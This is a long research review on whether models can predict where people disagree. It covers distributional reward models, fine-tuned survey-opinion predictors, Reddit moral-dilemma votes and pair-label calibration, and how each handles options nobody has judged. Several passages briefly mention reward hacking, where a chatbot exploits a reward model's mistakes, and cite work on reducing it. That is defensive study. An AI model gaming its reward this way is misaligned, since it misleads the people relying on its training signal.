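Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref and three other collections, then tested them on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. With MultiPref as the training data, one version of their method scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 71.7 percent for a Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.2 percent. Both benchmarks used requests from new sources, but they measured how well models predict the preferred reply, not how well they identify divisive ones. The researchers also found that choosing replies by a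 lower quantile produced better replies, according to another reward model's scores.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, came closer to comparing disagreement with novelty. Their model also predicts a normal distribution for each reply, and they measure uncertainty by its average overlap with the distributions of other replies. The overlap of two distributions is

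√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

They reversed some of the training labels to simulate disagreement. Uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached one half and fell beyond it, as it should. Uncertainty was also higher on five other collections than on ordinary chat: two of math problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese.

Like an image classifier's entropy, the score therefore responds to both contradictory labels and unfamiliar material. That suits its purpose of keeping a chatbot from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but not a system meant to find only contested options.

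The overlap formula can also miss divisive replies. Suppose a typical reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A middling reply with the same distribution has an overlap of 1 with it, while a joke with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 has an overlap of only 0.62. If most replies have similar means, the joke therefore counts as less uncertain than the middling reply.

Neither test used human disagreement, and both compared averages over whole collections, so they don't show whether the score can identify individual contested replies. In the same tests, the differences among five separately trained reward models didn't track the reversed labels or the unfamiliar subjects. But *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses such differences as a novelty score for individual replies and cites earlier work in which these differences detected unfamiliar replies. A model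 ensemble may detect strange replies but not a change of subject.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses differences among models to measure lack of knowledge and differences among annotators to measure disagreement. It then combines the two measures into one penalty, and its tests used artificial noise. None of these studies compares how well a distributional reward model and a novelty score find new replies that divide real people.

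### Current practice

Reward models still normally give each reply a single score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry form canonical, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure as fitting one reward to everyone's pooled judgments. Researchers continue to propose alternatives, such as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which both predict full distributions. But the usual benchmarks test whether a model chooses the right reply, so a developer gains little on them by predicting disagreement well. Training data is another obstacle, because few public datasets keep several people's separate judgments of the same pair of replies.

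Standard models also struggle when the right reply depends on the user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests written so that only one of four differently styled replies was suitable. The best model chose correctly 49.27 percent of the time. Each request contained the relevant preference, so hidden context can't fully explain the errors.

Developers often use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with these judges. The judge they tested picked a winner for 73.1 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 percent of those on which they disagreed. In another test, it gave an average score of 6.94 out of 10 to replies that asked the user for clarification and 8.48 to replies that answered several interpretations at once. A chatbot trained on such a judge's scores would learn to ask for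 clarification less often.

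## Survey questions and moral dilemmas that were held out of training

A reward model always predicts which reply people prefer, even when it has to score a new kind of reply. In opinion surveys, by contrast, one population answers thousands of different questions, so researchers can withhold a whole question from a model and compare its prediction with people's real answers. Collections of moral dilemmas allow a similar test, because people always judge whether someone was in the wrong, but each dilemma involves a different conflict. These tests are closer than any of the earlier ones to the case of an option that nobody has judged.

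### Missing answers and unasked questions

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972, but 60 percent of its questions appeared only once. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) built a model to predict the missing answers. They used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions and classified each answer as positive, such as "agree" or "yes", or negative.

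The model describes each question, respondent and year with a list of 50 numbers. It gets the question's numbers from its wording using Alpaca-7B, a language model that Kim and Lee did not retrain. It learns the other two lists from the survey answers, so people who answer alike get similar numbers. The model combines the three lists to predict the chance that a person would answer positively in a given year. A weighted average of these chances gives the predicted share of positive answers in the population.

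Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data at a time, in three ways.

| What they hid | AUROC for individual answers | Correlation of predicted and actual shares | Shares predicted within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

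The model could fill in a missing year of answers almost as well as a single missing answer. In years when other pollsters had asked a question but the GSS had not, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the pollsters' results. This is close to the 0.82 between the GSS and those pollsters when both asked the same question in the same year.

Accuracy fell sharply only when the model had no answers to the question. A correlation of 0.68 means the predictions account for about 46 percent of the variation between questions. Only 34.3 percent of the predicted shares were within 10 points of the actual shares.

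The quality of the predictions for unasked questions depended heavily on the language model. The AUROC was 0.701 with Alpaca-7B, 0.661 with the slightly smaller GPT-J-6B and 0.573 with the much smaller RoBERTa. All three models were trained on the same survey answers, so the difference probably comes from what they had learned about the questions' subjects from other text.

A system that defers needs an estimate of how much people disagree, which differs from the share who say yes. For a yes-or-no question, the disagreement probability is 2p(1 − p), where p is that share. A model that predicts a share of 30 percent when the true share is 70 percent is off by 40 points, but its disagreement probability is exactly right, at 0.42. If it predicts 95 percent and the true share is 80 percent, it is off by only 15 points, but its disagreement probability is 0.095 instead of 0.32.

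Kim and Lee did not report how well their model predicts disagreement. But they found that it underestimates how much answers vary within most demographic groups, and that it predicts individual answers somewhat less accurately when a question splits people evenly. Both findings suggest that it would do worst on the questions that divide people most, which are the most important ones for a system that predicts disagreement.

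### Training on the distribution of answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict answer distributions directly. Their training data, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each question has separate answer distributions for 22 groups, such as Republicans, Southerners and college graduates. Each prompt contains a group's name and a question, and training minimizes the KL divergence between the group's answer distribution and the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

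They tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 contentious questions from other rounds of the Pew panel, and on 133 GSS questions. They measured errors with the Wasserstein distance, as the 2025 competition did for ratings. To estimate the smallest distance a model could realistically achieve, they redrew the survey's respondents at random and compared the new sample's answers with the original ones.

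| Prediction | Pew questions | GSS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, only prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Redrawn respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting covers 27 percent of the distance from equal probabilities to the redrawn respondents in both surveys. Fine-tuning covers 57 percent on the Pew questions and 64 percent on the GSS questions, so changing the survey organization did not visibly worsen the predictions. Across four language models, fine-tuning reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 32 to 40 percent compared with the best alternative, less than the paper's claim of up to 46 percent.

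Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups that were missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, it closed an average of 43 percent of the gap between prompting and the redrawn respondents for these groups, compared with 47 percent for the 22 groups in the training data.

When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on just each group's most common answer, its distance on the Pew questions fell only from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full distributions reduced it to 0.106. They did not recalibrate the model trained on the most common answers, so overconfidence could explain part of the difference, as it did for the cyberbullying comments.

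More training data would reduce the distance only slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B, whose distance was 0.096, would need 25 times as many training examples to reach 0.07, which is still more than twice the distance for redrawn respondents.

The study doesn't report how well the fine-tuned models predict answers to their training questions. It therefore shows how much training helps on unseen questions, but not how much less accurate the models are on unseen questions than on training questions. Of these two studies, only Kim and Lee's measures that difference.

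The table shows by topic how much fine-tuning reduced the distance for questions from four rounds of the Pew panel, which gives some idea of what carries over. It leaves out Llama-3-70B because the paper's figures by topic for that model repeat its figures by population group, apparently by mistake.

| Topic | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in science | 67% | 60% | 54% |
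| Gender and leadership | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Guns | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 35% | 8% | 9% |

The training data included another round on gender and leadership but none devoted to guns, and the models improved only slightly more on gender and leadership than on guns. The training data also included a round called "Americans and their data", yet two of the three models hardly improved on privacy and surveillance. That is discouraging for a system that has to predict opinions about a kitchen camera. But the result is based on only 19 questions, so it may be due to which ones Pew happened to ask.

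### One topic to another, one year to the next

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) ran a stricter experiment, training a model on one survey topic at a time and testing it on all the others. Predictions improved for almost every pair of topics. The paper concludes that topics are not independent, since a question about religion, for example, may also concern politics or gender.

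The model may simply have learned what survey answers look like in general. Chat models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on the Pew questions, far worse than giving every option the same probability. Training on any topic would correct this. To separate the two explanations, researchers could swap the answer distributions among training questions that use the same scale. Any improvement that remained after the swap could not come from knowledge of the topics.

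Another way to withhold answers is to test a model on surveys conducted after its training data ended. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the GLES survey from early 2025 and with health interviews from the second half of 2024. Neither of its two models could have read the health data, which came out after both models did. This is less certain for GLES. One model has a stated training cutoff before the survey, though stated cutoffs can be wrong. The other has no stated cutoff and came out after the GLES data. The survey had also asked the same ten GLES questions in 2021.

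With older surveys, the risk is that a model may have seen the results during training. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-4o mini may have read summaries of the 2022 survey whose results it had to predict. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses four models, only one of which has a stated training cutoff before the survey's publication. The researchers reasoned that a model that had memorized the results would predict each country's figure almost exactly. They also altered or removed parts of the prompt to see whether the models were inferring the figures rather than recalling them.

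People's answers to the same question can change over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions with repeated surveys from many countries. The predictions differed little between years, and the models captured the direction of large shifts in attitudes better than their size. Naming the year in the prompt did not reliably help. A system that relied on such a model might predict disagreement about a question that people had since settled, or miss a new disagreement.

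Models have even more trouble with a fast-moving event. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) trained models to recognize the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. The training comments came from the first month, and the test comments came from the rest of August, when people had started to discuss new actors and new concerns. The models lost 19 to 28 points of F1, although the language, the platforms and the broad event were the same. The study measured sentiment, not disagreement, but a disagreement predictor would have to interpret the same unfamiliar comments.

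### Votes on who was in the wrong

On one Reddit forum, people describe something they did or might do and ask whether they are in the wrong. Others answer with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these anecdotes, with 626,714 votes. Half of the anecdotes had eight votes or fewer. In one, the poster said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and closed the door, and all seven voters sided with the poster.

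Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the anecdote, to make the votes more independent. They also recovered the original text of each anecdote, because posters sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, and the edits could reveal the verdict to the model.

They also made a simpler collection of about 10,000 pairs of actions, mostly taken from the anecdotes' titles. Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. For example, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

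An ordinary classifier's prediction of 0.5 can mean either that the voters are divided or that the model doesn't know which verdict they will agree on. Lourie and colleagues separated the two with a Dirichlet-multinomial model. The network gives each verdict j a positive number α_j instead of a probability, and the chance of each successive vote is

P(next vote is j) = (α_j + votes for j so far) / (Σ_k α_k + all votes so far)

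Multiplying these chances gives the probability of the whole set of votes, and training makes that probability as high as possible.

Suppose there are only two verdicts. If both numbers are equal, the first vote is equally likely to go either way. When both are 50, the second vote agrees with the first 51/101, or 50 percent, of the time. When both are 0.1, it agrees 1.1/1.2, or 92 percent, of the time. The first prediction describes a case that divides people, while the second describes one where people mostly agree but the model can't predict which verdict they will choose.

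A model of this kind could also handle the scarred retina, where the doctors agree on a grade but the photograph doesn't show which one. But it needs at least two votes on some items, because the two predictions don't differ until the second vote.

### How close a model could get

Even a model that predicted exactly how a population would split could not predict each person's vote. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the lowest loss that any model could achieve. They fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the anecdotes and combined it with each anecdote's own votes to estimate the true split. They then calculated the average loss of a model that predicted that split for each anecdote. In simulations, this estimate of the lowest loss was within about 1 percent of the correct value. The table compares the estimate with the losses of actual predictions.

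| Prediction | Loss on anecdotes | Loss on pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Best model (RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial layer) | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.498 |

In both collections, the best model gets about two thirds of the way from equal probabilities to the best possible loss. But equal probabilities are a weak baseline for the anecdotes, because 54 percent of the votes blame the other person. Predicting the overall vote shares for every anecdote would give a loss of about 1.13, and the best model gets only about a quarter of the way from there to the best possible loss. This supports the paper's conclusion that models have more trouble with complicated stories than with basic ethical judgments.

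In a separate comparison, training RoBERTa on all the votes instead of the majority verdict reduced its loss on the anecdotes only from 1.043 to 1.027. The gain may have been small because Lourie and colleagues had recalibrated every model first.

The estimate of the best possible loss assumes that people vote independently, but commenters can read earlier replies. If they tend to follow the first few, the outcome depends partly on who happened to comment first, which no model can learn from the anecdote. The best possible loss from the text alone may therefore be considerably higher than 0.742.

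### How models do as consensus falls

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested larger and newer models on posts from the same forum, without training them on its votes. They took several steps to keep the models from recognizing the posts:

1. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, after the training data of the GPT models they used had ended.
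2. GPT-4o mini retold each post as a plain dilemma, without the forum's characteristic language.
3. They asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each retelling appeared to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never recognized.

This left 1,618 dilemmas, and an average of 32 people had voted on whether the behavior in each was acceptable. The models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people. GPT models were off by an average of about 25 percentage points, and a panel that combined different models was off by 22.

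The models came close to the human shares when nearly everyone agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the average error rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Always predicting 50 percent would have been off by at most 10 points on dilemmas where the majority was no larger than 60 percent.

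These errors do not show whether a model's predictions could be used to decide when a system should ask. Suppose a model splits 95 to 5 on every dilemma that people agree about and 80 to 20 on every dilemma that divides them evenly. It is 30 points off on the divisive dilemmas, but it ranks them all above the others, so a system with the right threshold would always ask at the right time. Another model with the same average error might rank the dilemmas at random. Russo and colleagues did not report a rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement.

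They reduced the error by giving the model a list of values, such as honesty or autonomy, before each judgment. The list was drawn from values that commenters had mentioned in dilemmas on the same topic. The average error fell from 22 to 8 points overall and from 31 to 5 points on dilemmas with low consensus. However, they took the values from comments on the same 1,618 dilemmas, so this was not a test on withheld data.

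The 5-point error is also surprisingly small, since the share of heads in 32 tosses of a fair coin differs from 50% by 7 points on average. The error may be this small because the figure compares averages over many dilemmas, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in everyday social situations. All 25 models it tested were far from the human distribution when consensus was low, and most came much closer as consensus rose. But *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found the reverse on a forum where people ask whether to leave a relationship. The models stayed cautious even when the community agreed almost unanimously that the person should leave, so the gap between their advice and the most popular comment grew from 0.17 to 0.34 as the researchers restricted the comparison to posts with more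 agreement.

The two patterns are compatible if models give much the same advice whatever people think. Their error is then smallest where people agree with that advice and largest where people agree on the opposite. A system could not treat a model's steady answer as a sign that people agree in either case.

### A withheld question is not necessarily new

Researchers withheld the survey questions and dilemmas in these tests by removing their answers from the training data. A question is new if nobody had asked people that question, or anything much like it, when the model's training text was written, and few if any of these were new. A model can predict the answers to a withheld question from several kinds of information that are not available for a new one.

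A held-out question may be a paraphrase of a training question. Suh and colleagues compared the wording of their training and test questions and found that a similarity score of 0.87 or higher identified all the pairs that asked the same thing. But two questions can ask different things and still get nearly the same answers. In one of their examples, the survey asked white Americans how well the designers of AI programs take the views of Asian adults into account, and asked the same about Hispanic adults. For each question, 51 percent were not sure. A model trained on one of these questions would have little left to predict when tested on the other.

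Language models may also have been trained on the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could accurately recall items from widely used psychological questionnaires and had learned how to score them. Checking for exact wording can miss this kind of exposure. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ruled out memorization of a questionnaire's Lithuanian wording, but not exposure to an English version.

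Stable political divisions are another source. If a survey has asked about fuel standards and environmental spending, a model can predict who will support a carbon tax by recognizing which side the tax belongs to. In Kim and Lee's data, answers were easier to fill in for questions that correlated strongly with political ideology, but that correlation accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences between questions, so the model must have used much else as well.

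Kim and Lee also removed the questions most correlated with the one they wanted to predict, and accuracy hardly changed even without the top 50. In another test, they removed whole groups of related questions, and the correlation between predicted and actual shares was still 0.937. These results are encouraging, but both tests concerned missing years, so the model could still learn from answers to the same question in other years.

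Finally, the language model's training data may cover the topic even if the question was held out. If researchers withheld everything the tenants have said about a kitchen camera, the training data would still include many arguments about surveillance at work. Survey topics are especially likely to be covered, because survey designers tend to ask about an issue only once it has attracted public interest. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their test covers only questions related to something the GSS has asked, and does not show how well the model would predict opinions on a subject the survey has never touched, such as K-pop.

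The predictions remain just as useful for familiar topics, and most of a system's decisions will resemble something people have already discussed. But the AUROC of 0.701 on withheld questions isn't a reliable estimate for questions about unfamiliar topics, where it could be much lower.

### What a stricter test would remove

A stricter test would have to remove these sources of information one at a time, to show how much of the accuracy depends on each:

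1. **Related questions.** Researchers would withhold a whole topic in every year, along with any other question whose answers correlate strongly with those they want to predict. A check of the wording alone would miss many of these.
2. **Public discussion.** They would use a language model whose training text ended before the topic arose. For example, they could test a model trained only on text from before 2020 on questions about pandemic restrictions. For current topics, they would record the predictions first and survey people afterwards.
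3. **The usual shape of the answers.** They would compare the model with two simple rivals, one that copies the answers to the most similar training question and one that predicts the average distribution for questions with the same scale.

Removing related questions also leaves the model with less training data. To account for this, researchers could train a second model with the same number of questions removed at random. The loss from having less data may be modest, since models trained on a quarter of SubPOP achieved 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from training on all of it.

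With moral dilemmas, researchers can also change one detail and check whether the prediction changes as people's judgments do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in a set of dilemmas. People's judgments shifted in all three cases, most when the relationships changed. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same way. A model that has only learned how people usually judge a type of story would fail this test, even if it had never seen that particular story.

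The score should be the rank correlation between predicted and measured contestedness, with a novelty score tested on the same questions. Neither survey study made that comparison, although Kim and Lee came close. They measured how similar each question's wording was, on average, to all the others, and found that their model predicted answers to unusual questions only slightly less well. In that survey, unfamiliar wording only weakly indicated that a prediction might be wrong. Their measure doesn't cover questions further from the survey's usual subjects. Even the strictest hold-out would only test opinions that people already have when someone asks them.

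## Options without precedent: what past labels can and cannot tell

A predictive model gives a number even for an option that nobody has judged. If it predicts that half of the tenants would accept a kitchen camera, the tenants may be split, or nearly all may agree and the model can't predict which answer they would give. Lourie and colleagues' model of Reddit verdicts distinguished these cases by learning from several votes per anecdote. Two papers from 2024 show how a model can learn the difference from items with at least two labels each, and they prove when its estimates are correct. If a model can learn from past labels where its predictions are unreliable, these methods should work best.

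### What a second label adds

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) observe in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a student who knows the answer gains nothing by copying from a classmate, so the benefit of copying shows how much the student doesn't know. They train a model on items that two people have labeled independently. In effect, the model predicts the first label, then receives that label and predicts the second.

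Suppose a model can't tell certain items apart and gives each of them a 0.5 probability of "yes". If half of all people would say yes to each item, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's answer to the same item. But if 20 percent of people would say yes to each item in one half of the set and 80 percent to each item in the other half, a first "yes" makes it more likely that the item is one of the popular ones. Two people would both say yes in (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 34 percent of cases, so after a first "yes" the probability of a second is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

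Two labels differ 32 percent of the time for these items, not 50 percent. If p is an item's share of "yes" answers and p̄ is the average share, then

average of 2p(1 − p) = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2 × variance of p

The variance of p is 0.3² = 0.09, and twice that is the gap of 0.18. This is the variance that the model has missed by treating different items as the same. The model can calculate it from its own predictions:

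V = P(yes) × (P(second yes, after a first yes) − P(yes)) = 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09

With one label per item, the labels would be half "yes" and half "no" in either case. Soft-label training uses several labels per item but doesn't solve the problem, because for items the model can't tell apart, the loss depends only on their average label distribution. The best prediction is therefore 0.5 in both cases.

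Johnson and colleagues prove that V limits the model's error if its predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs of labels occur as often as it predicts. For any β between 0 and 1, the predicted share is then off by √(V/β) or more for at most a fraction β of items. With β at 0.05, at least 95 percent of items with a V of 0.0005 have a true share within 10 percentage points of the prediction. For items with a V of 0.09, the same β gives a limit of 1.34, which is uninformative because two shares can't differ by more than 1.

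### Pairs compared with ensembles

The experiments used CIFAR-10H, with 5,000 pictures for training and validation and the other 5,000 for the final test. A harder version had extra categories, and the middle of each picture was scrambled. The table compares each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error, measured against the annotators' label distributions.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual error | Predicted variance, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
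|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 although its actual error nearly tripled. Its networks probably made the same mistakes, so their predictions still agreed. Pair prediction gave much better estimates in both versions.

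The ensemble and the better of the two pair models were equally accurate on the original pictures, at 94.9 percent. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a general measure of whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty are correct, and likewise finds large differences between methods with similar predictive performance. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are reliable.

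In another experiment, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model was shown the patch only half of the time. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when it wasn't shown the patch. Johnson and colleagues trained their model on two expert paths for each lake, so it could detect that the experts had information it lacked. Rules based on this signal rejected the risky crossings and chose paths around the lake.

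A system that defers should behave in much the same way. But the patch was hidden in half of the model's training examples, so the model had plenty of training with this particular kind of missing information.

### From two labels to many

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. In its example, which is similar to the one about the scarred retina, a model gives each X-ray in a group a 50 percent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Two doctors will disagree about half of the scans if every scan is ambiguous, but about none if half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't.

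Their predictor gives each item a mixture, a set of possible label distributions with a probability for each. In the earlier example, the mixture would be a 50 percent chance that 20 percent of people say yes and a 50 percent chance that 80 percent do. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all items given the same mixture, each label distribution occurs as often as the mixture predicts.

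The standard formula for dividing an ensemble's uncertainty then gives correct results on average. In the example, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy within the mixture is 0.72 bits, the true average for people's answers to those items. The remaining 0.28 bits arise because the model cannot tell the items apart.

Two labels per item can be used to estimate only the mean and variance of the share of people who say yes across a mixture of items. A second group of items could have everyone saying yes to 18 percent, everyone saying no to 18 percent, and people splitting evenly on the remaining 64 percent. As in the first group, the average share would be 0.5, the variance would be 0.09, and two labels would differ 32 percent of the time. But people disagree to the same extent about every item in the first group, while more than a third of the items in the second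 are unanimous. Even three labels per item wouldn't distinguish the groups. Four would, because they split two to two 15 percent of the time in the first group and 24 percent in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues found that they could add mixtures to an ordinary classifier after training:

1. Sort the pictures into 100 groups, according to the classifier's most likely category and the probability it gives that category.
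2. Collect k labels for each of a set of calibration pictures.
3. Use the label distributions in each group as the predicted mixture for any new picture that falls into it.

The researchers tested this on about 36,000 pictures of faces, each of which ten people had labeled with an emotion. The labels had an average entropy of 0.6 (using natural logarithms). With one label per face, the error in the estimated entropy was 0.615, because a single label cannot show disagreement. The error fell to 0.349 with two labels, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. The ten-label error is somewhat understated, because the researchers also used ten labels per face to measure the true entropy.

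On CIFAR-10H, the error was 0.307 with two labels, 0.026 with fifty, and 0.308 for an ensemble. These figures are harder to interpret because the paper reports an average label entropy of 0.17. If the entropy and the error use the same scale and weighting, a model that always predicted complete agreement should have an error of only about 0.17.

Among the pictures that the model ranked highest for each kind of uncertainty, those with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from unusual angles or in tight close-ups, and people found them fairly easy to identify. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely blurry or ambiguous, and annotators had disagreed on them. Within one collection, then, the method can separate unusual pictures that people agree on from contested ones.

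### Sampling many models instead

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without learning from pairs. They used Reddit comments that three to five people had labeled using 28 emotion categories. They kept RoBERTa fixed and trained only a final layer on soft labels, using a Bayesian sampling method that produced 30 plausible versions of that layer. They then split the uncertainty of the 30 predictions using the same formula as for an ensemble.

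The predictions were closer to people's label distributions than an ensemble's were, with a distance of 0.490 compared with 0.528. But temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's distance to 0.470, below the 0.490 of the predictions. The same sampling method reached 0.492 with majority labels, so soft labels contributed almost nothing.

The aleatoric estimate also had a rank correlation with disagreement of 0.489 on the validation comments (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.78) and 0.336 on the test comments. But these figures compare averages for about 23 emotions, not individual comments, so the model may have learned which emotions people tend to disagree about without being able to identify the contested comments. All the comments came from one collection, so the study doesn't show how either estimate behaves on material from outside it.

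### Where the guarantee ends

The proofs for pairs and for mixtures both concern averages over items from the population that supplied the training data. Suppose a system has assigned the same mixture to 1,000 past purchases, and the mixture is correct for them as a group. It now assigns that mixture to the kitchen camera because the request resembles earlier ones for kitchen equipment. The mixture would remain almost exactly right for the group of 1,001, whether half of the tenants object to the camera or all of them do. Having fifty people judge every past purchase would make the estimate of the group's mixture very precise, but it wouldn't show whether the camera belongs in the group.

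Ahdritz and colleagues list out-of-distribution detection among their open questions. *JUCAL* explains that people rarely label exactly the same input in two different contexts, so models infer disagreement from how labels vary among nearly identical inputs. This inference is reasonable if the true label distribution changes little from one such input to the next, but an unprecedented option has no nearly identical inputs to infer from.

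An experiment by Johnson and colleagues shows that a model's confidence scores can be miscalibrated outside the training population. The model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number." Its confidence in a statement was the probability it assigned to the statement, divided by the probability it would assign after seeing another speaker make the same statement. For the statement that digit 2,506 is six, the probability rose from 0.008 to 0.032, which gives a confidence of 0.25. A calibrated model's confidence can never exceed 1, but this model's occasionally exceeded 10,000, usually when it had produced a malformed sentence unlike anything in its training data.

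Johnson and colleagues recommend treating any value far from 1 as a warning, which would catch these cases but miss a new statement whose confidence was wrong and happened to be close to 1.

Differences among the models in an ensemble can also disappear from their probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. *JUCAL* gives an example in which the models' scores grow further apart as inputs move away from the training data, while their probabilities move closer together. Suppose two models score "yes" 2 and 4 points above "no", which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98. Further from the training data, the margins might be 10 and 20 points. The scores differ more, but both probabilities are almost exactly 1, so the ensemble's prediction appears certain.

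### Two predictors with identical records

Two predictors can agree about every past option and still disagree about a new one. Let d(x) be the disagreement probability that some well-tested predictor gives option x. Let z(x) be 1 if the option involves filming people and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose no past option involved filming. Now define

A(x) = d(x)

B(x) = (1 − z(x)) × d(x) + z(x) × 0.5

| Option | Has filming | A's prediction | B's prediction |
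|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Turn the heating down to 19 °C | no | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Put a camera in the kitchen | yes | 0.04 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same loss, AUROC and higher-order calibration on every past option, so no number of past labels can show which is right about the camera. Unlike Young's proof, this argument doesn't assume that old cases contain no information about the new one. The tenants' past answers may well be related to their views on cameras, but a learner has to start with some assumption about how.

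That idea often comes from details of training. In a simple linear model, training never adjusts the weight of a feature that is always 0, because the feature has no effect on any prediction. Weight decay, a common technique that gradually shrinks all weights, then reduces that weight to 0. The result is a predictor like A, which ignores filming. Every model in an ensemble trained this way would also ignore it, so they would all predict that the camera was uncontroversial.

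Every prediction relies on some assumption beyond the labels, but some assumptions have much better evidence than others. This answers the objection that the same construction would also cast doubt on predictions about familiar decisions, such as tomorrow's thermostat setting, if z(x) were 1 for every decision after today. The tenants have argued about the heating every winter, so it is reasonable to expect them to do so again.

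Tests on withheld questions, such as Kim and Lee's, can provide similar evidence about how well a learner generalizes to new issues. A language model trained on text about workplace surveillance might well lead to a predictor like B, but if nobody has ever discussed an issue, there is no such text to train it on.

A novelty score can't show which of A and B is right either. If its features include filming, it can signal to the system that they might disagree here.

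### Opinions that don't exist yet

The camera example has so far assumed a true label distribution, which the predictor may fail to estimate. A new issue may not have a true distribution. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reviews sixty years of behavioral research on answers that don't reflect a settled opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers on several issues were close to random. Later research found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate".

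People even answer questions about things that don't exist. A 2019 University of Cincinnati news item, *Vanity Fair*, describes how the political scientist George Bishop surveyed people about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented. A third of them gave a firm opinion. Real but unfamiliar issues have a similar effect. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, which the public knew little about. Opinions varied greatly with the wording and the answer options, because people searched the question for clues.

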